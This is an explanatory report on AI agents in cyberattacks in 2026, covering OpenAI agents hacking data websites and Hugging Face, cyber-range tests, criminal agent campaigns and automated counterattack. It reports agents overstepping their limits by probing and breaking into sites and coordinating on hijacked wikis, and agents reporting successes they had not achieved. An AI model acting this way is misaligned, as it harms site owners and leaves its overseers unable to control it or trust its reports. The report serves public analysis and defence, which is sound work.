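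Much of this activity came from agents that were looking for public information, not taking hacking tests, and that used aggressive methods when a website didn't provide it easily. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the statistics website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers traced agent activity back to at least March 6, two months before OpenAI's agent failed to reach its spreadsheet files, but linked only some of the activity to OpenAI.

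A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more attempts, both crude and unsuccessful, one against the US Department of Education and the other against Library and Archives Canada. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that agents sent the department's website more than 200,000 requests on June 17, an average of over two a second. They seem to have wanted figures on school counsellors and bullying to answer a question in a published test of research skills. This was disproportionate even before the agents tried to break in, because they were flooding a public website for a statistic it offered to everyone.

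The department found no effect on its services. The researchers found no case in these records where agents had obtained non-public information, and they do not confidently attribute the two attempts to OpenAI. The Australian government, however, said that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public information, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). Another investigation, by the forensics company Asymmetric Security, found that OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) notes that most of the data was public.

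Agents had set up message boards outside OpenAI too. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of them took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents left links to help each other with their tasks. On other sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

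Agents can therefore exceed their scope or cooperate without permission over something as ordinary as a missing statistic, not only in an impossible hacking test. These cases come from training and testing, where agents may lack the instructions and monitoring that customers' versions have, so they do not contradict OpenAI's claim that those safeguards greatly reduce the problem. Nobody has published how many runs these cases were drawn from, so it is impossible to say how often agents with ordinary tasks behave this way.

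## From fixed worms to agents that adapt

OpenAI's agents ended up in Hugging Face's servers because they kept trying another method whenever one failed. Automated attacks did enormous damage long before they could adapt like this. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without help, and the famous ones followed rules that their programmers had fixed in advance. Comparing worms with agents helps show how much an attacker gains from the ability to change plan.

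### Two worms in 2017

WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 2017. It entered Windows computers through a weakness in file sharing, encrypted their files, demanded a ransom and scanned for other computers with the same weakness. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the worm could enter only computers without it. *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), says the worm reached between 3 and 16 million computers. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million.

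NotPetya, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, followed on June 27. It arrived in an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread by itself through company networks. It could also spread using logins it found on infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones. Victims who paid the ransom could not recover their data. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, and the Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

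SQL Slammer, an older worm, spread much faster than either. According to Hutchins, the number of machines it infected in 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer becomes a million in under three minutes, if enough machines are vulnerable.

Worms spread fast because they make almost no decisions. Every copy follows the same rules, so they all make the same mistakes. NotPetya's makers were attacking Ukraine, but the worm had no rule to stop it from spreading to other countries, and it even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

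WannaCry contained a mistake that helped its victims. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a certain web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Hutchins registered it on the day of the outbreak, which disarmed copies all over the world. Of the millions of computers the worm reached, it encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, or between 1% and 7%. NotPetya had no central switch. Researchers found that a file with a particular name would protect a computer, but somebody had to put the file on each machine.

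An agent might have got around an obstacle like Hutchins's web address, but agents can have a single point of failure too. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign all depended on Claude, so Anthropic could stop them by closing the attackers' accounts. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers avoid that dependence.

### How far agents get through a network

At the start of 2026, agents were not very adaptable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on isolated hacking exercises and found that the models typically succeeded on the first try or not at all. After an error, they failed to find the fault or change strategy.

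The team, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also built 32 more realistic environments. These are the scores of the two best models:

| Environment | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vulnerable machine | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| Several machines, usually including sound ones | 7 | 37% | 37% |
| Machines reachable only through one another | 5 | 13% | 7% |
| A vulnerable machine behind a firewall | 3 | 33% | 33% |

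Machines without vulnerabilities lowered the scores because agents wasted time on them. No model finished the longest chain. Some captured the first machine but could not use what they learned there to reach the next. The firewall results are doubtful because Liu and colleagues write that no model passed any of those tests, while their table shows three models passing one each.

Even the better scores overstate how reliable the agents are, because a single success in five attempts counted as a pass. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would pass 67% of the time.

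Canadian researchers found that agents attacking an office network completed the most tasks when they followed an expert's plan. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) gave agents a foothold in the network and two chains of tasks, one of nine and one of ten. Some agents worked entirely on their own, some wrote a plan first, and some followed the expert's plan. Failures were common in all three groups. The agents mistyped commands, lost track of which logins they had, and struggled when the environment was unstable. But the expert knew the network, which an attacker usually doesn't, and a plan written for one network may be useless on the next.

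AISI has run the most informative series of tests on whole networks. Its range The Last Ones simulates a weakly defended company that takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of that model and for a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range.

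| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
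| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row in December are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of achieving that.

AISI's Zero Energy cyber range imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI planted no route through it and protected it with many standard measures, including encrypted internal traffic, security software on the machines and a separate workstation for administrators. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received no logins and no instructions beyond the objective. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents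 do this on its ranges before.

The finding that agents succeed at once or not at all is therefore out of date for the strongest models. An attacker can't get through a network that has no planted route by getting everything right the first time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. Signs of this change appeared in the spring, when Mythos Preview completed more steps the more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it was allowed to use, with no levelling off at the limit of 100 million.

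Weaker models may still fail in the old way. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on a set of network-attack exercises in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, but it failed every time on Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

### Measuring adaptability

The simplest measure is the share of steps an agent completes. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, or 69%, although it finished only three attempts in ten. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish. An attacker who wants the data at step 32 may gain nothing from completing 22 steps, but the victim still has an intruder on much of the network.

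Recovery after failure is closer to what people mean by adaptability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each works 80% of the time, and one failure ends the attack. The attack then succeeds about once in 1,260 attempts. If the agent notices each failure and can retry the step once, with the same 80% chance of success, the attack succeeds 27% of the time. With two retries per step, it succeeds 77% of the time.

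The extra tries help only if they differ from the first. An agent that repeats a wrong command gains nothing, so a count of retries can indicate either persistence or confusion. Mamun and colleagues count retries but also record premature progression, or moving on before a step has worked. A second model judges each task and gives credit only when there is evidence that it succeeded. This matters because agents report success on tasks they have not completed.

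Cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts, combines skill and persistence in one figure that an attacker would care about. Hutchins estimates that each attempt by Mythos Preview in April cost between $2,500 and $12,500, so each complete attack cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that in December there were no failed attempts, and the median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

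The cost fell by a factor of between 50 and 250 in about eight months, on a harder network. Greater skill explains only part of the drop. If every attempt in April used its full budget, each success took about 333 million tokens, compared with a median of 73 million for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rest comes from a much lower price per token, and perhaps from differences in how Hutchins and AISI calculated the cost. Even so, $168 would pay the $60-an-hour penetration tester in the university study for less than three hours.

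None of these measures counts how many different targets one system can handle. WannaCry worked on millions of machines, but they were all of one kind. Liu and colleagues' 32 environments come closer to measuring variety, and scores there fell as the targets became less uniform. A model that has solved Zero Energy 12 times has handled only one network, so its perfect score does not predict how it would do against the next 12 companies.

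OpenAI gives particular weight to adaptability when it classifies its models' cyber risk. A model can reach "Critical", the highest level, if it can devise and carry out a new strategy from start to finish against a well-protected target, given only a general goal. AISI's results support OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at that level.

### One attack or a whole campaign

Most of these tests measure adaptation within a single attack, and the agent retains nothing when the run ends. In Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, the five attempts were independent, so an agent on its fifth attempt had learned nothing from the first four.

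Learning across a campaign means using what worked on one target against the next. A worm doesn't do this, and behaves on its millionth computer exactly as it did on its first. In older attacks, people did the learning. The criminals behind Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million computers by the time police shut it down in 2021, first had it send forged emails to each victim's contacts. Between versions, they came up with a new trick and programmed it to find messages the victim had not yet answered and reply to them.

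Suppose an agent needs 15.4 hours to find a way into one company, and a hundred companies have similar networks. Starting from nothing each time would take 1,540 hours. If the agent records its method and needs only an hour to reuse it at each of the other 99 companies, the campaign takes about 114 hours.

Once recorded, the method is a fixed rule again, like a worm's. It is fast and takes little computation, but one repair can block it everywhere, and any mistake in it spreads to every agent that reads it. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents shared both useful discoveries and a false belief in this way. A capable agent still has an advantage over a worm, because it can go back to experimenting when the shared method stops working.

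### The price of adapting

A worm's behaviour is mostly predictable once someone has analysed it. Hutchins could stop WannaCry because the rule that disarmed it was in its code. An agent's next step, however, depends on what it has just observed, and the same model can behave differently in identical conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy, for example, took 5 hours and 18 minutes, a third of its median time. An attacker who deploys such an agent does not know in advance which route it will take or how much detectable activity it will create.

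Agents may also go somewhere the operator did not intend, because an agent that drops its plan to adapt can also drop a limit. This happened in AISI's tests in July and at Hugging Face.

Worms also harmed people their makers had not chosen, and on a far larger scale. Even code that behaves predictably can have unpredictable effects on a network its author never saw. An agent can recognise that it has reached the wrong place, though not reliably. Google says Gemini recognised this in its accidental intrusions, whereas NotPetya could not have made that judgement about Maersk.

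Measuring an agent's reliability in advance is expensive. One thorough analysis of a worm covers every identical copy, but an agent has to be run many times. To be 95% confident that it goes out of scope in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in which it never does. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and duration, those runs would cost $504,000 and take more than five years of running time, though many can run at once. The result would hold only for the network and instructions used in the test.

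Agents can also find mistakes in the test itself. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with advice from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A configuration mistake still gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. As a result, the test is better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

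### The dispute over "machine speed"

Security companies increasingly warn of attacks at "machine speed", too fast for people to respond to. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that AI has turned attackers from people with tools into systems that operate by themselves, and urges the United States to speed up its automated defences. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in that advice.

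Hutchins replied in September 2026 that attacks have run at machine speed for decades and that stopping them doesn't require AI. Language models are slow by comparison. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

Hutchins concedes that people still do much of the work in targeted ransom attacks after the first machine is compromised. CrowdStrike measures how long these attackers then take to reach a second machine or a more powerful account. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. But the average had been falling steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Hutchins thinks an ordinary script could take the usual routes through a network, and that criminals have not bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough.

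He recommends ordinary remedies. Companies should store passwords where an intruder cannot copy them, give each machine a different administrator password, and block unnecessary direct connections between office computers. When an alarm that is almost never false goes off, a fixed rule should isolate the machine immediately, without AI. He has less faith in agents that sort alarms faster. If the company then takes 30 minutes to remove the intruder, an attacker who needs 29 will still succeed, even if the agent reads the alarm in a millisecond.

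That last argument applies only to agents that cannot act on what they find. An agent with authority to isolate machines also shortens the response, as it did in Canale's simulation. Hutchins has a stronger case for preferring a fixed rule for the clearest alarms, since a cover story cannot change what the rule does. He argues that a company can always reconnect a machine but cannot undo a ransom attack. This is nearly always right for an office laptop, but it doesn't account for what happens to patients while a hospital's records are offline.

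The most serious objection to Hutchins is about persistence rather than speed. A worm with only one way in fails on every machine where the owner has closed that route, while an agent can look for another. Suppose a network has ten possible routes to its most valuable data, and each is 90% likely to be closed. A worm that knows one route gets through 10% of the time. An agent that can find and try all ten gets through 65% of the time, if the chances are independent. If each route is 99% likely to be closed, the figures fall to 1% and just under 10%. Ordinary defences work against both, but a company facing the agent has to apply them far more thoroughly to get the same protection.

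Zero Energy supports this objection, because it had many of the ordinary defences and two models got through them in every completed run. It also overturns Hutchins's argument that the best attacking AI was too unreliable and expensive to interest criminals. He relied on Mythos Preview's three successes in ten, although AISI had reported six in ten for the newer version months before he wrote.

The test weakens his case for ordinary defences less than it seems to. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, the Windows feature he recommends for protecting stored passwords, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A measure like that can close several routes at once, and the calculation above does not include this effect. The range also had no people or AI responding to alarms. The median attack took 15.4 hours, so defenders would have had about 32 times as long as the 29 minutes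 that worry CrowdStrike's customers, provided something raised an alarm early on. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 52% of the exercises on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not get into any fully hardened target.

Thesis9 points out that the tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI describes its results as a floor, and a small network without cloud services or real users offers fewer ways in than most companies' networks do.

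Hutchins also wrote that attacks automated with AI were still extremely rare, which was a reasonable reading in September. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that month that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that by November 24 the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. However, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. This matched Hutchins's prediction of faster versions of existing attacks.

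He and the NCSC also agree that defenders have the harder job. An attacking agent usually learns at once whether a step has worked, while a defending one has to sift far more information, keep services running and avoid false positives. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If so, measures that require no decisions during an attack become more valuable. This supports Hutchins's advice, even where his view of the attackers is out of date.

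After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reassess their risk. The recommended measures are still ordinary, but the timetable is shorter. WannaCry's victims had two months to install Microsoft's patch before the attack. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

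## Criminal campaigns run by agents in 2026

In late April 2026, Google's threat intelligence staff said that mass attacks run entirely by agents were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In mid-November, Google described an intrusion that it believes involved no person at any stage. In the months between, security companies and journalists documented several criminal campaigns in which people set the aim and agents made most of the tactical decisions.

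| Campaign and month reported | What people decided | What agents decided | Tried | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice, June | The aim, in vague prompts | Most steps of the break-ins | – | 14 companies |
| Six-hour theft, September | The aim and a set of written instructions | How to build and run the operation, and how to fix faults | – | Thousands of logins |
| CyberStrikeAI, October | Probably the targets | What to test and how to follow up | At least 19 organisations | – |
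| Cairn, October | The kind of website, the aim and preferred tactics | The route into each website | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies |
| exploit_agent, November | How the system was to work | Which weakness to attack, and how | French websites | – |

### A novice, a six-hour theft and 44 agents

The novice used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agents did all the legwork but the hacker left large gaps in his own work. The agents made up for his lack of skill at breaking in, but not for his carelessness about protecting himself. Fourteen victims would be many for a beginner, but the agents' reliability is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts failed.

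Google's September threat report describes a faster operation, in which a criminal took over an organisation's cloud computing account and gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and some prepared instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents planned, built and ran a campaign in under six hours that stole thousands of logins from other organisations. They managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems without help. The criminal mainly contributed the instructions, which can be reused with almost no effort. The campaign ran on the hijacked account, so anyone tracing the attack would have found that organisation's addresses first.

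In October, TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, described three servers that attackers had left exposed. On one, a free tool called CyberStrikeAI divided an attack among 44 agents, which handled every stage from the first look at a target to the final report. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) says the agents tested the defences of at least 19 organisations within a short period, at least 16 of them in Japan. The agents wrote a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of evidence. The reports don't show that the agents broke into any of the organisations.

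People did more of the work on the other two servers. One attacker led a 24-day campaign, using a language model to plan and to build tools, and stole land records, business records and email data. This was the clearest theft in TrendAI's three cases. The other attacker, an experienced operator, used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI concludes that AI lets attackers do more work, but that they still look for systems that are easy to break into.

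### Where the 1,200-website figures come from

The largest campaign came to light partly because another criminal had been careless. In September, the Israeli security company Gambit recovered a server from an attack on online marketplaces and named the agent software it found there, including Cairn, a free system for solving problems with several agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), the first source for the campaign's figures, describes how its author, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, searched the internet for other copies of Cairn and found more than 20 open control panels that probably belonged to criminals. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group.

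Fagerland gave his findings to Reuters, which examined the records and identified the victims. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) attributes the attacks to a single hacker and reports more than 100 victim companies, including the tractor maker Deere. Claims Journal's version of the story, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), says the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites since September 25, at a cost of roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. The count of 1,200 websites may differ from the count of 1,100 projects only because Reuters counted later, or because some projects covered more than one website.

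Nobody outside the operation has seen a bill for that $5,000. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge estimated an average cost of $5 per project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%, which works out to $50 per successful project. NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty because it could not see how many tokens the agents had used. It also found that groups had different criteria for calling an operation complete.

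A hundred successes in 1,200 attempts is about 8%, slightly below NorForge's estimate, but this rate is approximate because it divides companies by websites. Some of the successes may also be false, as some of Claude's were in the 2025 espionage campaign. NorForge directly confirmed some of the break-ins, but Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

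In Cairn, a person gives the agents a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they discover on a shared board and use it to choose their next steps, and the person can add hints. In this campaign, the hacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and seems to have used software to supply the targets. A typical task listed online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. Software had already confirmed that each shop could take orders, so that the agents wouldn't waste effort on dead websites.

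Successful break-ins took about 23 hours each. A hundred of them would take 2,300 hours if done one after another, but the campaign had been running for only about 500. The agents must therefore have been working on at least four or five websites at once, and on about 55 if the failed attempts took as long.

In one attack that impressed Fagerland, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and, after hours of trial and error, reported a way into one of them. Unlike a criminal, an authorised tester would have had to check whether that system was in scope. The agents' persistence did not always lead to anything valuable. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the agents had reached a separate website containing only product support information.

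### The case without a person at any stage

Google's November case involves a system it calls exploit_agent. Otto reports that its agents watch for patches to widely used software, work out the weakness each one fixes, then write and launch an attack. No one has to approve these decisions. Russian comments in the code are a clue to who wrote it but do not identify a group or a government. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The campaign's success rate cannot be compared with the Cairn campaign's because there is no count of attempts and break-ins.

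People still built exploit_agent, gave it access to AI models, and presumably decided what sort of websites it should attack. Google's statement that there was no human in the loop applies only to the intrusion. It is also easier to show that software can run unattended than to prove that nobody intervened.

Fagerland had already told Reuters that agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without help. Google's claim to have found the first case is slightly different, because exploit_agent automated the discovery of weaknesses as well as the attacks. In Cairn, the operator could also add hints along the way.

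Other kinds of attacker use the same tools. Google saw Cairn and PentAGI used against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. Attackers use PentAGI despite the many false reports it produced in the tests by Conde and colleagues. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins with Cairn at organisations that payment-card thieves would be unlikely to target. Fagerland saw only financial motives on the open panels, but suspected that government spies would know how to lock theirs.

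### Why an 8% success rate can pay

An attack is worth attempting if

*s* × *V* > *c*,

where *s* is the chance of success, *V* is what a break-in earns and *c* is the cost of an attempt, whether it succeeds or not. At $5 an attempt and 8.3% success, a break-in has to earn more than $60. At NorForge's 10%, it has to earn more than $50. The $50 already includes the cost of the failures, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the 12 attempts needed for each success.

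Suppose a break-in earns $1,000 on average. The 1,200 attempts would cost about $6,000 at $5 each, and the hundred successes would bring in $100,000. The 1,100 failures would account for $5,500 of the cost, which is small compared with the income. Even if each attempt cost ten times NorForge's estimate, the hacker would still make a profit.

Paying a person to do the same work would change the result, because a professional tester earns $60 an hour and 23 hours would cost $1,380.

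| Earnings per break-in | Lowest success rate that pays, at $5 an attempt | Lowest success rate that pays, at $1,380 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | Never pays |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | Never pays |
| $10,000 | 0.05% | 14% |
| $100,000 | 0.005% | 1.4% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who would give up on a hopeless website long before 23 hours had passed. Still, it explains NorForge's view, reported in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026), that smaller online shops have become worth attacking for the first time. Criminals have long robbed small shops with simple scripts that try one known weakness everywhere, so "for the first time" is too strong, but a day of varied attempts on a single shop has become cheap.

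The $5 covers only the use of AI models. Hiring servers, selling stolen card details and avoiding the police also cost money. If those expenses add $20 per attempt, a break-in has to earn $300. If a quarter of the successes were false, the model cost of each real one would rise from $50 to $67.

Attackers can also make somebody else pay for the models, so another failure costs them almost nothing. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who open one trial account after another, and ITPro reports that others run AI on hijacked computers. One of the attackers TrendAI studied was looking for large amounts of cheap model capacity.

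### How defenders price the same error rate

A defensive agent with a precision of 8% would isolate about 11 healthy machines for every compromised one. In the earlier hospital example, that error rate would be acceptable for office laptops but not for the patient-records server. By contrast, a failed attack costs the criminal about $5 whether the target is a toy shop or a hospital.

The targets, including those where the attack failed, bear most of the other costs. If each of the 1,100 failed attacks took staff an hour to investigate, at $60 an hour, the targets would lose $66,000 in total. That is 13 times what the hacker is thought to have spent on the whole campaign, and it doesn't include repairing the hacked websites. Targets that never noticed the attacks avoided the expense of investigating them, but may have left the same weakness open to the next attempt.

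Mistakes of omission also harm the attacker less than the defender. If the agents overlook a weakness in one shop, the hacker can steal from another, whereas a defender who misses an intruder cannot make up for it by catching a different one. A tool with many false positives and false negatives can therefore be good enough for crime but too unreliable to run a company's defences without supervision.

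### When a mistake costs the attacker more

Google found that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, according to Otto. They leave noisy traces even when they succeed. These traces can help defenders end an attack early, particularly one that lasts 23 hours. If the target has a constant 3% chance per hour of noticing such an attack, it has about a 50% chance of noticing it before it succeeds.

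Losing half the successful attacks in this way would raise the Cairn hacker's cost per remaining success from $50 to about $100. The campaign would still be profitable if a break-in earned $1,000. With the same noise, a spy who needs documents from one particular company would face a 50% chance of losing the operation and alerting the target. Defenders therefore gain less than they might hope from catching individual attacks by criminals who have a thousand other targets, unless they share what they learn with those targets.

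Noise harms an attacker most when it reveals something the attacker wants to use again. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a working method of using a software weakness that the software's maker doesn't know about. Criminals had planned to use this one in a mass attack, but Google found it, told the maker and may have prevented the attack. If the exploit would have opened a thousand websites worth $1,000 each, its discovery cost the criminals up to $1 million.

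The exploit also contained an invented severity score, which did not stop it from working. The score was one of the signs that persuaded Google that an AI model had helped write the code.

Attackers with more to lose put more effort into checking. In the same report, Google describes APT45, a government-linked group, sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse weaknesses and test exploits. Other attackers experimented on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them. The makers of PROMPTSPY, an Android spying program that consults an AI model, gave the model rules intended to prevent hallucinations. Such checking requires few resources and creates no activity on the target's network.

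Criminals often exposed their own operations by mistake. slabb (2026), in *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, found that Cairn comes without a login. That default probably explains why so many operators made the same mistake of leaving their panels open. Anyone who found a panel could read the instructions and the names of targets. One panel also exposed full access to the server where an attacker kept stolen data.

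The attackers faced no immediate consequences for this mistake. Fagerland began finding the panels around October 2, and some were still online when he published his report on October 19. The panels exposed the victims a second time by displaying their passwords and access keys. An automated check classified 11% of the hundreds of secrets on the panels as valid. The other 89% were not necessarily invented, since some may have expired and such a tool may be unable to test others. Some legitimate penetration testers had made the same mistake and publicly exposed their clients' weaknesses.

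Much of the evidence about these campaigns comes from attackers who were careless with their servers. More careful criminals may be more successful, or may attack fewer targets to avoid attention. The 8% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for one campaign, but not for criminal agents in general.

### What the counts of exploits and zero-days can show

Hundreds of exploits, most of them useless, followed the two PHP patches of October 21. They are good evidence that people can now produce plausible attack code very quickly. They don't show how many attackers used the code or how many websites were compromised, and nobody has published how many of the working exploits AI wrote.

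A low success rate can still leave defenders with a serious problem. If 300 exploits appeared and each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 99.8%. The true chance may be lower, because models often make the same mistakes. Defenders have to find the few exploits that work among hundreds that don't, and they cannot safely assume that any are harmless until they finish.

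Google's count of exploited zero-days has risen sharply. Otto gives a monthly average of eight for 2025 and 11 for earlier in 2026, and a count of 22 for August 2026. If the average were still 11 and zero-days occurred independently, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 450 months. But zero-days often come in clusters, since one group may use several at once. August may also have been singled out because its count was the highest, so it could overstate the lasting increase.

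The rise is probably real, but the monthly totals cannot show how much of it AI caused. They include only the zero-days that somebody noticed, and defenders have become better at looking, partly with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit weaknesses. Faster discovery could raise the count if criminals find weaknesses first, or lower it if software makers do.

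Very few of these zero-days show signs of AI use. Based on Google's monthly rates, attackers exploited roughly 140 between January 2025 and April 2026, and the one in the May report was the first that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The true number developed with AI is probably higher, because the clues in that case included an invented score and textbook-style comments that a more careful criminal would have deleted.

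The zero-day count also excludes the attacks exploit_agent was built for, because that system starts from a patch, when the software's maker already knows about the weakness. A criminal could break into thousands of websites this way without adding to Google's total. To measure such attacks, researchers would need to record how soon after a patch's release the first successful break-in occurs and how many websites are still unpatched at that point.

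Broader statements about attackers' use of AI are even harder to interpret. Cybersecurity Dive quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that people can now assume all attackers use AI "in some capacity". Google's examples include an Iranian-linked group that used AI to find email addresses and translate messages. Such a group may use AI every day without letting an agent make any tactical decisions.

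## Who may let a machine decide, and who answers for its mistakes

Criminals can use agents to attack strangers without anyone's permission. Governments are supposed to follow rules, but they too have been tempted by automatic attacks, and for longer. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the magazine Wired about a secret programme called MonsterMind (quoted in Schneier, 2014, *New Snowden Interview in Wired*). The software would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack and block it, as other programs had done for decades. It would then fire back at the apparent source "with no human involvement".

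Automatic strike-back was not a new idea even then; a reader of Schneier's post pointed to a 2003 conference paper on it. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports that MonsterMind was still "in the works" and that the NSA declined to discuss it, so it isn't clear how much of the program the agency built.

Snowden objected that attackers often route attacks through computers in innocent third countries and can fake the source, as SecurityWeek also reported. He said somebody in China could make an attack look Russian, and the United States would end up shooting back at a Russian hospital.

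### From a wrong culprit to a strike on a bystander

An attacker who takes over a hospital's computer can launch an attack from it. The defending software correctly detects the attack and traces it to the hospital's address, but mistakes the computer's owner for the attacker. If the software counterattacks, it disables a machine that patients may depend on, while the attacker moves to another one. Floods of junk traffic are even easier to disguise, because the sender needs no reply and can put a false return address on every message.

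In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, running much of the attack from an unrelated company's service that they had taken over. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, and an automatic counterattack would have hit the unrelated company.

Detection errors and attribution errors both add to the number of counterattacks that hit the wrong target. If 90% of a system's alarms signal real attacks, and it traces 80% of those attacks to the right culprit, 72 of every 100 counterattacks hit the attacker. Another 10 respond to false alarms, and 18 respond to real attacks but hit the wrong party.

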